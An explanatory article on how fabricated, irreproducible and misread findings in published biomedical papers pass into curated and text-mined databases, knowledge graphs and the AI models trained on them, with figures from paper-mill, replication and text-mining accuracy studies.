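# How AI models for science inherit errors from databases built from published papers

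## From published papers to databases to trained models

A literature-mined database takes its entries from published papers. Biology and drug discovery have many of them. One holds millions of measurements of how tightly chemicals bind to proteins, and another lists the genes that researchers have linked to each disease. Trained readers fill some of these databases, software fills others, and several of the largest use both. Scientists look things up in these databases and train AI models on them. A model trained on enough recorded drug-protein or gene-disease pairs can score pairs that nobody has tested. False entries enter the training data in the same format as true ones.

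Drug developers want such scores because most of their projects fail. Buniello, Suveges and colleagues (2024) write in *Open Targets Platform* that one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials is approved. They also cite studies suggesting that developers can double the odds of approval if they better understand what causes the disease when they choose the target, which is the gene or protein that the drug should act on. Much of the work with these databases is a search for good targets.

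### Three kinds of database

Drug-target databases record what a chemical does to a protein. At ChEMBL, which the European Bioinformatics Institute runs, curators extract each measurement of a compound's biological activity from every paper in seven medicinal chemistry journals. Zdrazil, Felix and colleagues (2023), in *The ChEMBL Database in 2023*, counted more than 20.3 million measurements on 2.4 million compounds. Only about 9 million of the measurements came from publications. Most of the rest came from datasets that laboratories deposited directly or the team imported from other public databases.

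BindingDB, at the University of California San Diego, is narrower. Nearly all of its 2.9 million entries are affinities, measurements of how strongly one small molecule binds one well-defined protein. Liu, Hwang and colleagues (2024) explain in *BindingDB in 2024* that their staff turned to US patents about a decade ago, partly because ChEMBL already covered the key journals and partly because patents have a more regular layout than articles.

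Gene-disease databases link genes to the illnesses in which they may play a part. DISEASES, from a research centre in Copenhagen, combines links entered by human experts, results from genetic studies of large populations, and text mining, in which software extracts statements from papers. *Diseases 2.0* (Grissa, Junge and colleagues, 2022) reports that text mining supplies more than 60% of the database's better-supported associations. The Open Targets Platform, a joint project of academic institutes and drug companies, draws on more than 20 public sources, including mouse experiments, lists of approved drugs, and text mining. The 2025 release used in *Temporal trends in evidence supporting novel drug target discovery* held 3.6 million associations between targets and diseases.

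Interaction databases describe what molecules do to one another. Reactome is the most selective of the well-known ones. *Eight quick tips for using the reactome knowledgebase* (Li, Milacic and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a searchable online textbook of human molecular physiology. *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* (Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports that its experts have described 16,002 reactions from 41,373 literature references. Outside reviewers check the experts' work. STRING aims for broad coverage, linking pairs of proteins in thousands of organisms if they contribute to a common function, even if they don't touch. Some of its links come from papers and others from comparing genomes or patterns of gene activity. The Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, at North Carolina State University, covers the effects of drugs and other chemicals on genes and diseases.

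### How a finding leaves the paper

In curation, trained people read papers and enter the findings in a database, which is slow work. Mendez, Gaulton and colleagues (2018), in *ChEMBL*, describe a curator who redraws each compound's structure, sometimes piecing it together from a table that lists only the parts that vary. The curator also looks up older papers to learn how the authors ran the test, and types in numbers from an image of a graph.

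*Integrating AI-powered text mining from PubTator into the manual curation workflow* (Wiegers, Davis and colleagues, 2025) lists at least eleven ways that papers write the name of a single gene, the aryl hydrocarbon receptor. The curator has to match each name in a paper to one identified gene, drug or disease, a step called grounding or normalization. For instance, a curator at the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database enters HMOX1, the gene's official symbol, when a paper uses "HO-1". The entry form will not save a relation until every name in it is valid. Each relation also includes its paper's number in PubMed, the US index of biomedical literature, as a record of where the entry came from, known as its provenance.

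Text mining does the same job without a human reader. Grissa and colleagues use software to search millions of PubMed abstracts and full-text articles for names in a dictionary of genes and diseases. The software replaces each match with a standard identifier and counts how often a given gene and a given disease occur together, without interpreting what the text says about them. It gives more weight to pairs that appear in the same sentence than to pairs in the same paragraph, and the least weight to pairs that only appear in the same paper. It then compares the count with what would be expected by chance.

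*Lit-OTAR framework for extracting biological evidences from literature* (Tirunagari, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer system that supplies Open Targets with text-mined links. A neural network replaces the dictionary for recognising names, and a later step matches those names to database entries. But the system still counts two names in the same sentence as an association. The team chose to keep even sentences that state no relation between the two, and left users to filter them out. For STRING, by contrast, Szklarczyk, Nastou and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to judge whether a sentence reports that one protein regulates another, and in which direction. They describe in *The STRING database in 2025* how they ran it on more than 1.2 billion protein pairs found in single sentences.

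The argument for accepting text mining's cruder reading is that it can cover papers no curator will ever open. Databases that rely on manual work almost certainly miss relevant findings, as *A large-scale evaluation of NLP-derived chemical-gene/protein relationships from the scientific literature* points out. Some databases combine the two methods. Curators at the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database now work with abstracts in which an AI tool has already marked the names and linked them to standard identifiers. BindingDB's software drafts each patent's data, and two people then check the draft against the document, one after the other.

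### Knowledge graphs, and databases copied from other databases

To train a model on several databases at once, researchers usually merge them into a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are things such as drugs, genes and diseases and whose links are stated relations between them. *Biomedical Knowledge Graph* (Lu, Goi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of entities, a set of relations and a set of facts, where each fact is a triple (head, relation, tail). An example is (drug A, inhibits, protein B). The type of relation matters. *A Review of Biomedical Datasets Relating to Drug Discovery* (Bonner, Barrett and colleagues, 2021) notes that a link between a drug and a disease could mean that the drug treats the disease, or that somebody tried it and it failed.

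Bonner and colleagues also warn that links in this field are less trustworthy than those in other fields. Carefully curated findings appear alongside statements that software extracted from text. Many results also hold only for a certain dose, time or genetic background, and a bare triple can't record these conditions.

People who build knowledge graphs download database files and seldom read the papers behind them. In *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023) merged 20 resources into PrimeKG, a graph of 129,375 nodes and about 4 million links. The resources include Reactome, the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database and DisGeNET, a collection of gene-disease links. They downloaded most of the files in May and June 2021. Later corrections to those databases reach PrimeKG only if someone rebuilds it.

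The source databases also copy from each other. Most of the BindingDB data that its own staff did not curate comes from ChEMBL. ChEMBL has imported BindingDB's data from about 1,900 US patents, and both supply data to PubChem, a large public chemical database. STRING imports from Reactome. DISEASES imports curated links from the protein database UniProt, and its own text-mined links appear in GeneCards, a popular reference site on human genes. So when two databases report the same relation, both entries may come from a single paper.

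Copies of copies are also common. VitaGraph (Madeddu, Testa and colleagues, July 2026) is a cleaned and enlarged version of an earlier graph, the Drug Repurposing Knowledge Graph, which had combined six databases, including STRING and a text-mined collection called GNBR. A claim that software extracted from a sentence for GNBR can therefore end up in VitaGraph after being copied twice. The record of where data came from can be lost in the process. Madeddu and colleagues found that the older graph labeled biological pathways with internal codes inherited from another compilation, Hetionet. One of the codes, PC7_6941, matched nothing in the pathway database it seemed to refer to. They replaced all 1,822 pathway nodes with new ones from Reactome.

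### The models that learn from these data

Three main kinds of model learn from this material. One is the drug-target predictor, which estimates how strongly a molecule and a protein bind from descriptions of both. It needs many measured examples, and *Advances in Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction via Deep Learning* covers BindingDB as one of the standard datasets for this.

A link-prediction model scores relations that are absent from a knowledge graph in order to propose new ones. Typically it represents every node and every relation as a list of numbers, adjusts the numbers until recorded triples score higher than random ones, and then scores the missing relations. *Bridging the computational-experimental gap* (2026) describes a typical use, an attempt to predict the "indication" link, which means that a drug treats a disease, between Alzheimer's disease and each of the 7,957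 drugs in PrimeKG. It used the graph that Chandak and colleagues had assembled from the 2021 downloads.

Wiegers and colleagues describe a simpler method that shows the principle more clearly and involves no training, in which the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database links its entries to form new hypotheses. If one paper reports that sildenafil raises the activity of the gene ADIPOQ, and another reports that ADIPOQ is a possible target for treating poor blood supply to the heart, the database infers that sildenafil might affect that condition. This hypothesis is no more reliable than the weaker of the two papers.

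Language models can take in the same findings from papers in their training data, or by looking up papers or a knowledge graph while composing an answer. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging data and discovery*, recommend the lookup as a way to keep models from making things up, which assumes that the graph is right. They also describe using language models to build the graphs by extracting relations from papers. STRING, for example, uses a language model to extract regulatory relations. On the Open Targets Platform, a commercial language model writes short summaries of what a paper reports about a gene and a disease.

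### Four ways an entry can be wrong

A database entry may rest on a **fabricated finding**, meaning that the experiment never took place or somebody altered the results. The entry is then false even if the curator or software copied the paper perfectly.

A published measurement may be wrong because of an honest mistake, such as using an impure reagent or making a slip in the analysis. Liu and colleagues concede that BindingDB's staff have difficulty discovering errors in the source document. Such an error may stand out if another laboratory has measured the same molecule against the same protein and got a very different number, but for many pairs there is no other measurement.

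A database entry can be wrong even when the paper is right, because the paper was misread or miscopied. In BindingDB, the most common error of this kind is a value that is off by a factor of 1,000 because someone entered nanomolar for micromolar or the reverse. The second most common is the wrong protein, usually when a document reports tests on several related ones. Mendez and colleagues also mention compounds drawn with the wrong arrangement of atoms. Text-mining software can record a link between a gene and a disease when the paper reports that they are unrelated, because both names appear in the same sentence.

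A database may also contain findings that were **withdrawn and never removed**. A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. The paper may have been fraudulent or mistaken, so this category overlaps with fabrication and honest error. It is a separate category because the correction has been published but has not reached the database. Whether it does depends on how people maintain the database. Grissa and colleagues rebuild their corpus every weekend, so a retracted article drops out once PubMed has marked it. A graph built once from downloaded files has no way to remove retracted articles.

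Comparing a database entry with its paper will catch a misreading, but it won't catch a fabricated or mistaken result in the paper itself, because the entry and the paper will agree.

### An invented example: gene X and stomach cancer

Consider a hypothetical case in which a paper mill, a business that sells fabricated papers or authorship on them, produces a manuscript about gene X. According to the manuscript, stomach cancer cells grew more slowly after researchers silenced gene X, meaning they stopped it from producing its protein. Nobody did the experiment. The growth curves are made up, and the photographs of cells come from an unrelated article. A journal accepts the paper, and PubMed lists an abstract with the sentence "Silencing gene X slows the growth of gastric cancer."

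At the next weekly update, text-mining software scans the abstract. It matches "gene X" to a gene identifier and "gastric cancer" to the standard entry for stomach cancer, then adds one to the count of times the two have appeared together. Some months later, a curator at another database reads the full paper. Her job is to enter what the paper reports, and she cannot see the laboratory's records. She correctly records that gene X is associated with stomach cancer and adds the paper's PubMed number. A third database imports both the text-mined link and the curated one. It gives the pair a higher evidence score, which rates how well supported a relation is, even though both links come from the same paper.

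Next, a research group downloads the curated file to build a knowledge graph. The group turns each row into a triple, including (gene X, associated with, stomach cancer). The graph's format has no column for PubMed numbers, so the group leaves them out. It then adds a second triple, which is true, from a drug-target database (drug A, inhibits, protein of gene X).

The group trains a link-prediction model on the graph and uses it to rank possible treatments for stomach cancer. Drug A comes out near the top. The path to it has the same two kinds of step as the inference about sildenafil, but one of the steps is false. A drug-target predictor would not have been affected, since the fabricated paper contains no binding measurement for it to learn from. A language model might be, because if a scientist asks why drug A looks promising, it can find the paper and answer that gene X drives the growth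 of stomach tumours and that drug A blocks the gene's protein.

Three years after publication, a reader recognises the photographs, and the journal retracts the paper. The text-mined count goes down at the next update. The curated entry stays until someone at that database checks its references against a list of retractions. The triple remains in the knowledge graph, and a search for the retracted paper will not find it because the triple has no PubMed number. The group trained its model long ago, so drug A's ranking does not change.

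## False findings in the source papers

Nobody knows exactly how many biomedical papers report experiments that never took place. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that paper mills produced about 3% of papers in biology and medicine, and a count of more than 400,000 suspected mill papers over 20 years. Researchers also invent data without paper mills. *How to fight fake papers* (Wittau and Seifert, 2024) reviews a survey of 6,813 academics in the Netherlands that estimated the prevalence of data fabrication at 4.2%. It also covers a study in which researchers checked the images in more than 20,000 papers by hand and found problematic duplicates in 3.8% of them.

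These averages cover fields with very different rates. Fabricated papers seem to make up a much larger share of laboratory research on cancer genes than of medicine as a whole, and gene-disease databases store the kind of finding this research reports, such as "gene X promotes stomach cancer". Honest mistakes are harder to count because somebody has to repeat the experiment. Replication attempts so far suggest that these mistakes may be a larger source of false entries than fabrication.

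### How paper mills work

A mill's customers are researchers who need publications. Wittau and Seifert explain that mills advertise papers online and sell places in the list of authors. The price depends on the place and on the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite it. The mill then handles submission and peer review for the customer. Scancar and colleagues mention one Russian mill that sold papers to more than 800 scholars in at least 39 countries. They also report that mills send the same manuscript to several journals at once and may bribe editors. After buying a smaller publisher, Hindawi, the publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers and closed 19 journals within two years.

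To write many papers cheaply, a paper mill probably uses a template with gaps for the gene, the disease and the drug. *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* explains that studies of single human genes suit this method well. Their datasets are small enough to make up with basic text and image software, whereas faking a dataset that covers the whole genome might take as much work as collecting a real one. Single-gene studies also use common techniques, so mills can easily find writers who know them.

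A mill can produce many studies from one template by combining thousands of genes with dozens of cancers. It can also vary the cancer drug and the microRNA, a short RNA molecule that turns down the activity of other genes. Park, West and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, point out that microRNAs mostly have numbers for names, such as miR-145. These are harder to remember than gene names, so readers may be slower to notice a long series of similar papers.

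In the suspect papers that Park and colleagues found, the main gene was usually a well-studied one. It had a median of 167 papers in PubMed, compared with 31 for human protein-coding genes in general. The researchers had expected paper mills to favour obscure genes, which few reviewers know anything about. They think mills choose well-known genes because editors and readers take more interest in them. Because these genes are well studied, the false claims are mixed in with many genuine ones about the same gene.

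Editors can sometimes expose fabrication by asking for the original data. Wittau and Seifert describe an editor who requested it for 41 submissions that looked odd. Of these, 21 were withdrawn without any data being sent, and too little was sent for another 19. But few editors have made such requests for papers already in print, so researchers who want to estimate how common fabrication is have to work with the published text.

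### A classifier trained on retracted papers

Scancar and colleagues trained a language model to recognise the wording of papers from paper mills. They took their examples from the Retraction Watch database, which lists retractions and the reasons for them. It contained 2,202 retracted cancer papers with usable abstracts that Retraction Watch had labelled as mill products.

The model also needed 2,202 genuine papers for comparison. Because nobody can certify that a paper is genuine, the team chose papers from sources where paper-mill articles are probably rare. About a third came from Swedish, Finnish and Norwegian institutions, and another third from four prestigious journals. Most of the rest were highly cited papers from Taiwan, which the team included so that the model would not just learn to recognise the English of Chinese speakers. Only 101 came from institutions in mainland China.

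The model, a version of the fairly small language model BERT, used only titles and abstracts. It estimated the probability that each sentence came from a mill paper, then averaged these probabilities to score the paper. It correctly classified 91% of 551 papers that were not in its training data, catching 87% of the mill papers and wrongly flagging 4% of the others. In a second test, on 3,094 papers that image experts had listed as suspicious and 3,100 new comparison papers, it again flagged 87% of the suspicious papers and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the comparison papers.

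The team then ran the model on 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024, and it flagged 261,245 of them (9.87%). The flagged share rose from about 1% a year in the early 2000s to more than 15% by the early 2020s. The model also flagged more than 10% of the 2022 cancer papers in the top tenth of journals by impact factor.

The model flagged 22% of papers on stomach cancer, 21% on bone cancer and 20% on liver cancer, but under 2% of papers in epidemiology. It flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions and 2% of those from American ones.

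A flag means that a paper's title and abstract resemble those of retracted mill papers, which doesn't prove fraud. A genuine paper may share a mill's phrases because the mill copied them from it, or because its authors unknowingly imitated mill papers in their field. Scancar and colleagues calculate that if mills wrote 10% of cancer papers, about 30% of flags would be wrong. Out of 1,000 papers, the model would catch 87 of the 100 mill papers and wrongly flag about 36 of the other 900. If mills wrote only 3%, it would catch 26 mill papers and wrongly flag 39 genuine ones, so most flags would be wrong.

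The error rate could also be higher on ordinary papers than in the tests, because the comparison papers came from elite journals and a handful of countries. A genuine paper from a provincial Chinese hospital may look much more like a mill paper than a paper in *Cell* does. The team argues against such a bias by noting that Chinese papers made up 90% of the mill papers the model missed, but only 47% of all the test papers. This is weak evidence because half of the test papers were comparison papers, few of them Chinese, so most of the mill papers must have been Chinese, whether or not the model caught them. The tests contained too few genuine Chinese papers to show how often the model flags them by mistake.

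The details of the rise over time are also uncertain. Most of the retracted papers used to train the model appeared between 2013 and 2023, so it may not recognise older templates. The share of papers flagged fell slightly after 2022, possibly because journals became better at rejecting mill papers, mills changed their wording once they could use ChatGPT, or PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers.

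### Wrong sequences in papers about genes

Park and colleagues checked the DNA and RNA sequences in papers rather than the writing style. Experiments on a gene rely on short strands of DNA or RNA whose sequence of letters matches part of that gene, and papers usually print these sequences. Nobody can tell by eye which gene a sequence belongs to, so a wrong one easily gets past authors and reviewers. The team's software, Seek & Blastn, extracts each sequence and the paper's description of it, looks up which gene the sequence matches, and flags any contradiction. People then check the flagged papers by hand.

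Most of the wrong sequences were primers, pairs of short DNA strands that mark the two ends of a stretch of genetic material so that a laboratory can copy it and measure how active the gene is. If both primers match a different gene, the experiment measured that gene instead of the one in the paper's title. If only one is wrong, the reaction should normally produce nothing. Park and colleagues found 237 papers that combined a correct primer with one for a different gene. Most of the faulty pairs in their study should have failed, yet the papers reported the results that correct primers would give.

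Other wrong sequences were meant to silence a gene. In these experiments, a short RNA strand makes the cell destroy the messages it has copied from the matching gene. If the strand matches a different gene, a change in the cells is not evidence about the gene the paper names. The experiment also needs a control, a strand that matches no human gene, to show that the treatment itself has no effect. In 31 papers, the supposed control, or a close variant of it, matched the gene TPD52L2. In some papers, the control matched the gene under study. Both groups of cells should then have reacted the same way, but only the treated group reacted.

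In each of these cases, the experiment described in the paper could not have tested the claim. The claim may still be true, and another laboratory may have shown it properly, but this paper is no evidence for it. A curator who copies the claim into a database will not notice the problem unless she looks up the sequences.

Altogether, the software screened more than 11,700 papers and flagged 3,423. Manual checks confirmed 1,535 wrong sequences in 712 papers from 78 journals. The table shows where they appeared.

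| Papers screened by Park and colleagues | Number screened | With a wrong sequence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing of one of 17 genes in cancer cells | 174 | 75 | 43% |
| The microRNA miR-145 | 163 | 31 | 19% |
| The cancer drugs cisplatin and gemcitabine | 258 | 51 | 20% |
| The journal *Gene*, 2007–2018 | 7,399 | 128 | 2% |
| The journal *Oncology Reports*, 2014–2018 | 3,778 | 436 | 12% |

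These shares do not apply to gene research in general, because the team found the papers on genes, miR-145 and drugs with searches modelled on earlier problem papers, and chose the two journals because they had published such papers before. The true number in the two journals is probably higher than the table shows, because nobody checked the papers the software did not flag.

Park and colleagues say that some of the 712 papers almost certainly came from genuine research, not paper mills, and that somebody mistyped or mixed up a sequence. They find other mistakes harder to explain as accidents. About a fifth of the wrong primers matched the same gene in another species, usually rat or mouse, and an expert on the human gene would be unlikely to order those by mistake. Results that the listed sequences could not have produced are stronger evidence of fabrication than the wrong sequences alone.

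Scancar and colleagues later ran their classifier on the titles and abstracts of 567 cancer papers from this study. It flagged 75% of the papers without any data on the sequences. The two methods rely on unrelated signs, so their agreement makes both more believable. Wrong sequences also appear in journals with high impact factors. Wittau and Seifert summarise a follow-up study of 552 papers from two such cancer journals, where the share of papers with a wrong sequence reached 38% in one and 40% in the other in 2020.

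Journals had retracted only 11 of the 712 papers when Park and colleagues checked, and eight of the 11 notices did not mention the sequences. Other authors had cited the 712 papers more than 17,000 times. The team also searched five gene knowledge bases that rely on text mining and found between 1 and 207 of the papers in each, with the most in databases of microRNA function. Deleting every retracted paper from these databases would have removed at most 11 of the 712.

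### Where retracted papers gather

The studies so far started from fields that already looked suspicious. *The landscape of biomedical research* (González-Márquez, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) covered nearly all of biomedical research by mapping 21 million English abstracts from PubMed. A language model turned each abstract into a list of 768 numbers. A second program, which used no information about retractions, placed abstracts with similar lists close together on a flat map, so papers on the same narrow topic ended up near each other.

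The team then marked 11,756 retracted papers on the map. They make up less than 0.1% of all the papers but are very unevenly spread. In one region, which covers cancer drugs, marker genes and microRNAs, journals had retracted 4.2% of the papers, and in a small patch within it, roughly one in nine.

The team randomly picked 25 unretracted papers from the patch. Their titles were variations on "MicroRNA-X does Y by targeting Z in osteosarcoma" (a bone cancer). They also had similar structures and figures, and 24 of the 25 had authors at Chinese hospitals. This is what a template would produce, but it doesn't prove that the papers are fake.

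The Retraction Watch database, which became public soon afterwards, provided a partial check on the map. It listed another 3,572 retracted papers on the map that PubMed had not marked, and most of them were in regions that already looked suspicious. This is less reassuring about the rest of the literature, because retractions partly reflect where people have looked for fraud. Park and colleagues note that many fields don't use materials, such as DNA sequences, that anyone can check against a public record. Fabricated papers in those fields are harder to find, so a low retraction rate there may not mean that fraud is rare.

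### Honest findings that fail when repeated

Honest researchers can publish wrong results. With small samples, chance alone sometimes produces a difference between two groups of cells, and researchers are more likely to publish a difference than the lack of one. An effect may also be real but appear only under conditions that the paper doesn't mention. The direct way to check a result is to repeat the experiment.

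Two drug companies tested promising findings from cancer research and related fields before investing in them, and the results caused alarm. Bayer confirmed 25% of the findings it tested, and Amgen confirmed 11%. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* that neither company released much about which studies had failed or how it had tested them. Their Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology was meant to provide evidence that others could inspect.

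The project planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers published between 2010 and 2012, but completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes what went wrong with the rest. For example, many papers left out basic statistics, and the data needed to calculate effect sizes were publicly available for only 4 of the 193 experiments. The completed experiments are therefore not a random sample of the original list, which was itself not drawn at random from cancer research.

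The 50 experiments contained 158 separate effects, such as a drug's effect on tumour size and its effect on survival. In 136 cases the original paper had reported that something happened, and in the other 22 that nothing did. Since scientists disagree on what counts as a successful replication, the team used several criteria. The main results for the positive effects were these:

- The median effect in the repeated experiments was 85% smaller than in the originals, and 92% of the effects were smaller.
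- Of the 97 effects that the team could judge by five different yes-or-no criteria, 39 (40%) passed at least three.
- Of the same 97, 42 (43%) were statistically significant in the original direction. If the originals had been accurate, the team would have expected about 87%. Another seven were significant in the opposite direction.
- Of all 136, 79% at least pointed the same way as before, although pure chance would produce 50%.

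The most relevant number depends on what a database stores. A knowledge graph usually records that drug A slows tumour growth, but not by how much. Such an entry is still correct if the effect is real but much smaller than the paper reported, so 60% would overstate the share of false entries. Counting every effect in the right direction as confirmed would also be wrong, because half of all purely random results would point that way. The 85% drop is more worrying for a model that learns from the sizes of effects.

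A failed replication also doesn't show that the original finding was false. Errington and colleagues stress that the second laboratory may have done something differently, or that the effect may be real but narrower than the original researchers believed. But they were testing some of the field's best-known work, and they also describe failures that had serious consequences. One institute tested more than 100 possible drugs for the nerve disease ALS in mice after earlier studies had reported benefits, and found no effect from any of them. Eight of those drugs had already failed in clinical trials involving thousands of participants.

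Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine that selects ideas for clinical trials. They write that, on this evidence, the machine selects many findings that other laboratories cannot reproduce. A model trained on literature-mined databases to propose drugs similarly selects drugs to test, using the same findings.

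The rates of failed replication are much higher than any estimate of fraud, even the classifier's 15% of recent cancer papers. The two are hard to compare, because the fraud estimates are shares of papers, while the replication rates are shares of effects within a few prominent papers. Still, honest papers are far more common than fraudulent ones, and they can easily contain findings that will not hold up.

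### The genes that did not cause depression

Research on depression shows how a whole body of honest papers can be wrong. From the 1990s, psychiatrists and geneticists looked for "candidate genes", which seemed likely to matter given what was known about the brain. The best known was SLC6A4, which helps transport serotonin, a chemical messenger that many antidepressants act on. Studies going back about 20 years suggested that people with a short version of the gene were more prone to depression, especially after childhood trauma.

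*The Genetics of Major Depression* reported that a search in 2013 returned more than 1,500 articles on genetic associations with the illness, and that researchers had tested almost 200 genes. Few of the research groups agreed with each other. The usual remedy is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Other researchers had done this for 26 of the genes, and seven, including SLC6A4, were still statistically significant.

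In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019), Richard Border and his co-authors tested the idea much more rigorously. They identified 18 candidate genes that researchers had studied at least ten times each. Their samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people, far larger than those in the original studies. They registered their analyses in advance so they could not search the data for a favourable result and report only that. They tried several definitions of depression, including lifetime diagnosis and current severity, and tested whether the genes mattered more for people who had suffered abuse or poverty.

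The researchers found no clear evidence that any of the variants was linked to depression, alone or in combination with hardship. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. They also showed that errors in measuring depression were unlikely to explain these results, and concluded that the many earlier associations were probably false positives. In *Do ‘depression genes’ exist?* (2019), CU Boulder's account of the study, senior author Matthew Keller stresses that depression is still heritable. A great many genetic variants influence it, each by a tiny amount.

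This explains how so many studies could go wrong without fraud. A small study cannot detect a tiny effect, so any significant effect it reports will look large and is probably noise. Researchers also had many chances to find a significant result. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* notes that studies of how such genes interact with a person's circumstances often had modest samples and several outcomes to choose from. Pooling the published studies could not fully correct for this, because studies that found nothing were less likely to be published.

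Papers with honest but false findings are hard for a database to handle. Researchers did the experiments and reported the results, so journals have no misconduct to act on and will seldom retract the papers. A classifier trained on papers from paper mills is unlikely to flag them, and their DNA sequences may be correct. A curator who enters a link between SLC6A4 and depression from one of these papers has read it correctly. Text-mining software will count the two names as appearing together even in papers that reject the link.

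## Errors made when software and curators read the papers

A sound paper can still produce a false database entry if software or a curator misreads it. Comparing the entry with the paper would reveal the mistake, but these databases hold millions of entries and people have checked only small samples. In one large check of text-mining programs, between a fifth and two-thirds of the relations that a program had found only once were wrong. Estimates of how often curators make errors when recording protein interactions range from 2% to 45%, partly because the people making the estimates disagree about what counts as an error.

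### From a sentence to a database entry

Some text-mining software only counts how often two names appear together. More complex programs try to identify what a sentence claims in several steps, each of which can fail. *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale* (Bachman, Gyori and Sorger, 2023) gives examples of such failures, collected during the development of INDRA, a system that merges the output of several reading programs with entries from curated databases.

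A program starts by finding the protein names in a paper. Two programs processed a sentence reporting that the protein Shc associates with "epidermal growth factor (EGF) receptor". Both took only the first part of the receptor's name and recorded that Shc binds EGF, which is a different protein.

The next step is grounding, which matches names to identifiers. "ER" can mean estrogen receptor, endoplasmic reticulum (a network of membranes inside the cell) or emergency room, but several of the programs always chose the same meaning, whatever the article was about. Gene names can also be ambiguous. TPP1 is the official symbol of one gene and a nickname for another, ACD, and four programs picked the wrong gene.

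To correct these mistakes, INDRA uses models that predict the meaning of 179 abbreviations from the surrounding text, and a hand-made list of about 3,500 names that programs often get wrong or fail to match. It also addresses the opposite problem, in which one substance has several identifiers. Prostaglandin E2, for instance, has a different number in each of several chemical databases. Unless somebody links these numbers, two reports of the same finding look like findings about two substances.

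The program then has to identify the relation the sentence describes. One program, Sparser, recorded that the proteins MAOA and MAOB bind each other and listed ten papers as evidence. All ten described a statistical association, but Sparser had treated the word "association" as physical contact. Four programs recorded sentences such as "c-Jun binds to AP-1 sites" as binding between two proteins, although the sites are stretches of DNA. Programs can also join unrelated parts of a long sentence. One such sentence described how resting cells reduced both the phosphorylation of the protein eIF2α and the activity of the gene GADD153. (Phosphorylation is the attachment of a phosphate group, which cells often use to switch a protein on or off.) Three programs recorded that eIF2α phosphorylates GADD153.

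Programs also miss negations. In one paper, researchers wrote that they had failed to find direct phosphorylation of PPARγ by MST2, but three programs recorded that MST2 phosphorylates PPARγ. Hypotheses cause the same kind of error, since "we tested whether A causes B" contains the same names and verb as "A causes B". Some programs mark sentences that look like hypotheses, and INDRA deletes the statements that are based on them.

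A model trained on the output would learn all of these mistakes as facts, but some do more damage than others. Recording "EGF" instead of its receptor still identifies a closely related protein, while missing a "not" turns a paper's evidence against a relation into evidence for it.

### What six programs extracted from 567,507 articles

Bachman and colleagues ran INDRA on 567,507 articles that a public gene database lists as relevant to human genes. They had only the abstract for about two-thirds of the articles. Six reading programs processed all or part of the collection and produced about 5.9 million raw statements, such as "A phosphorylates B". INDRA added about 730,000 statements from curated databases.

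INDRA dropped 38% of the statements because they contained a name it could not match to any identifier. The most common of these names were vague words such as "expression", "activity" and "growth", so most of the loss was probably harmless. INDRA also removed statements about anything other than human genes and proteins. Finally, it checked the numbered positions at which proteins are phosphorylated. Papers often give the position in the mouse protein when they discuss the human one. INDRA dropped about 1% of statements because it could not reconcile the numbers, which usually indicated a reading error.

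Merging duplicates reduced the remaining statements, about 2.9 million, to about 900,000. The programs and databases supplied 2,494 pieces of evidence that the proteins TP53 and MDM2 bind each other, and 82 statements had more than 1,000 pieces of evidence each. But 63% of the statements rested on a single sentence or database entry, so if a program misread that sentence, the collection would contain no other evidence to reveal the error.

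### How often the programs were right

Two of the researchers, both trained biologists, measured accuracy by checking 1,800 statements against the sentences they were extracted from and, where necessary, the rest of the article. They counted a statement as correct if at least one sentence supported it. The table shows the results for five of the six programs, grouped by how many times each program had extracted the statement. The team left out the sixth because it had produced too little.

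| Program | Extracted once | Extracted twice | Extracted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparser | 9 of 25 correct (36%) | 13 of 25 (52%) | 19 of 21 (90%) |
| Reach | 57 of 119 (48%) | 26 of 41 (63%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| MedScan | 63 of 96 (66%) | 22 of 31 (71%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| TRIPS | 158 of 199 (79%) | 46 of 51 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| RLIMS-P | 87 of 109 (80%) | 24 of 26 (92%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |

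Some of these samples are very small, and the programs did not all have the same task. RLIMS-P looks only for phosphorylation. TRIPS read only abstracts, from 42,158 papers that the other programs had already linked to genes in one well-known cancer pathway. Sparser, Reach and MedScan read the whole collection and looked for many kinds of relation, and most of the 900,000 statements were each extracted by one of these three programs and no other. Their accuracy on statements they had extracted once was between 36% and 66%, so this range is the best guide to the accuracy of most of the statements.

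About 73% of the statements in the checked sample were correct. The share in the full collection is almost certainly lower, because the team deliberately sampled many statements with several mentions. A comparison with BioGRID, a curated database of interactions, gives a rough idea of how much lower. INDRA had collected about 127,000 statements that two human proteins bind each other, and 26,000 of these pairs were already in BioGRID. Using a model trained on the hand-checked sample, the team estimated that at least 28,600 of the other 101,000 were correct. That leaves up to 72,000 reading errors, more than half of all the binding statements.

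Repeated mentions of a statement improve accuracy less than the table suggests. When Reach was the only program to find a statement, accuracy rose between one mention and two, but further mentions made little difference. A program that misreads "association" once will probably misread it in every paper that uses the word the same way. INDRA's scoring formula allows for such repeated mistakes by separating each program's random errors from its systematic ones. Agreement between programs was a better sign that a statement was correct, although several programs sometimes made the same mistake, as they did with TPP1. The formula doesn't allow for these shared mistakes because it treats the programs' errors as independent.

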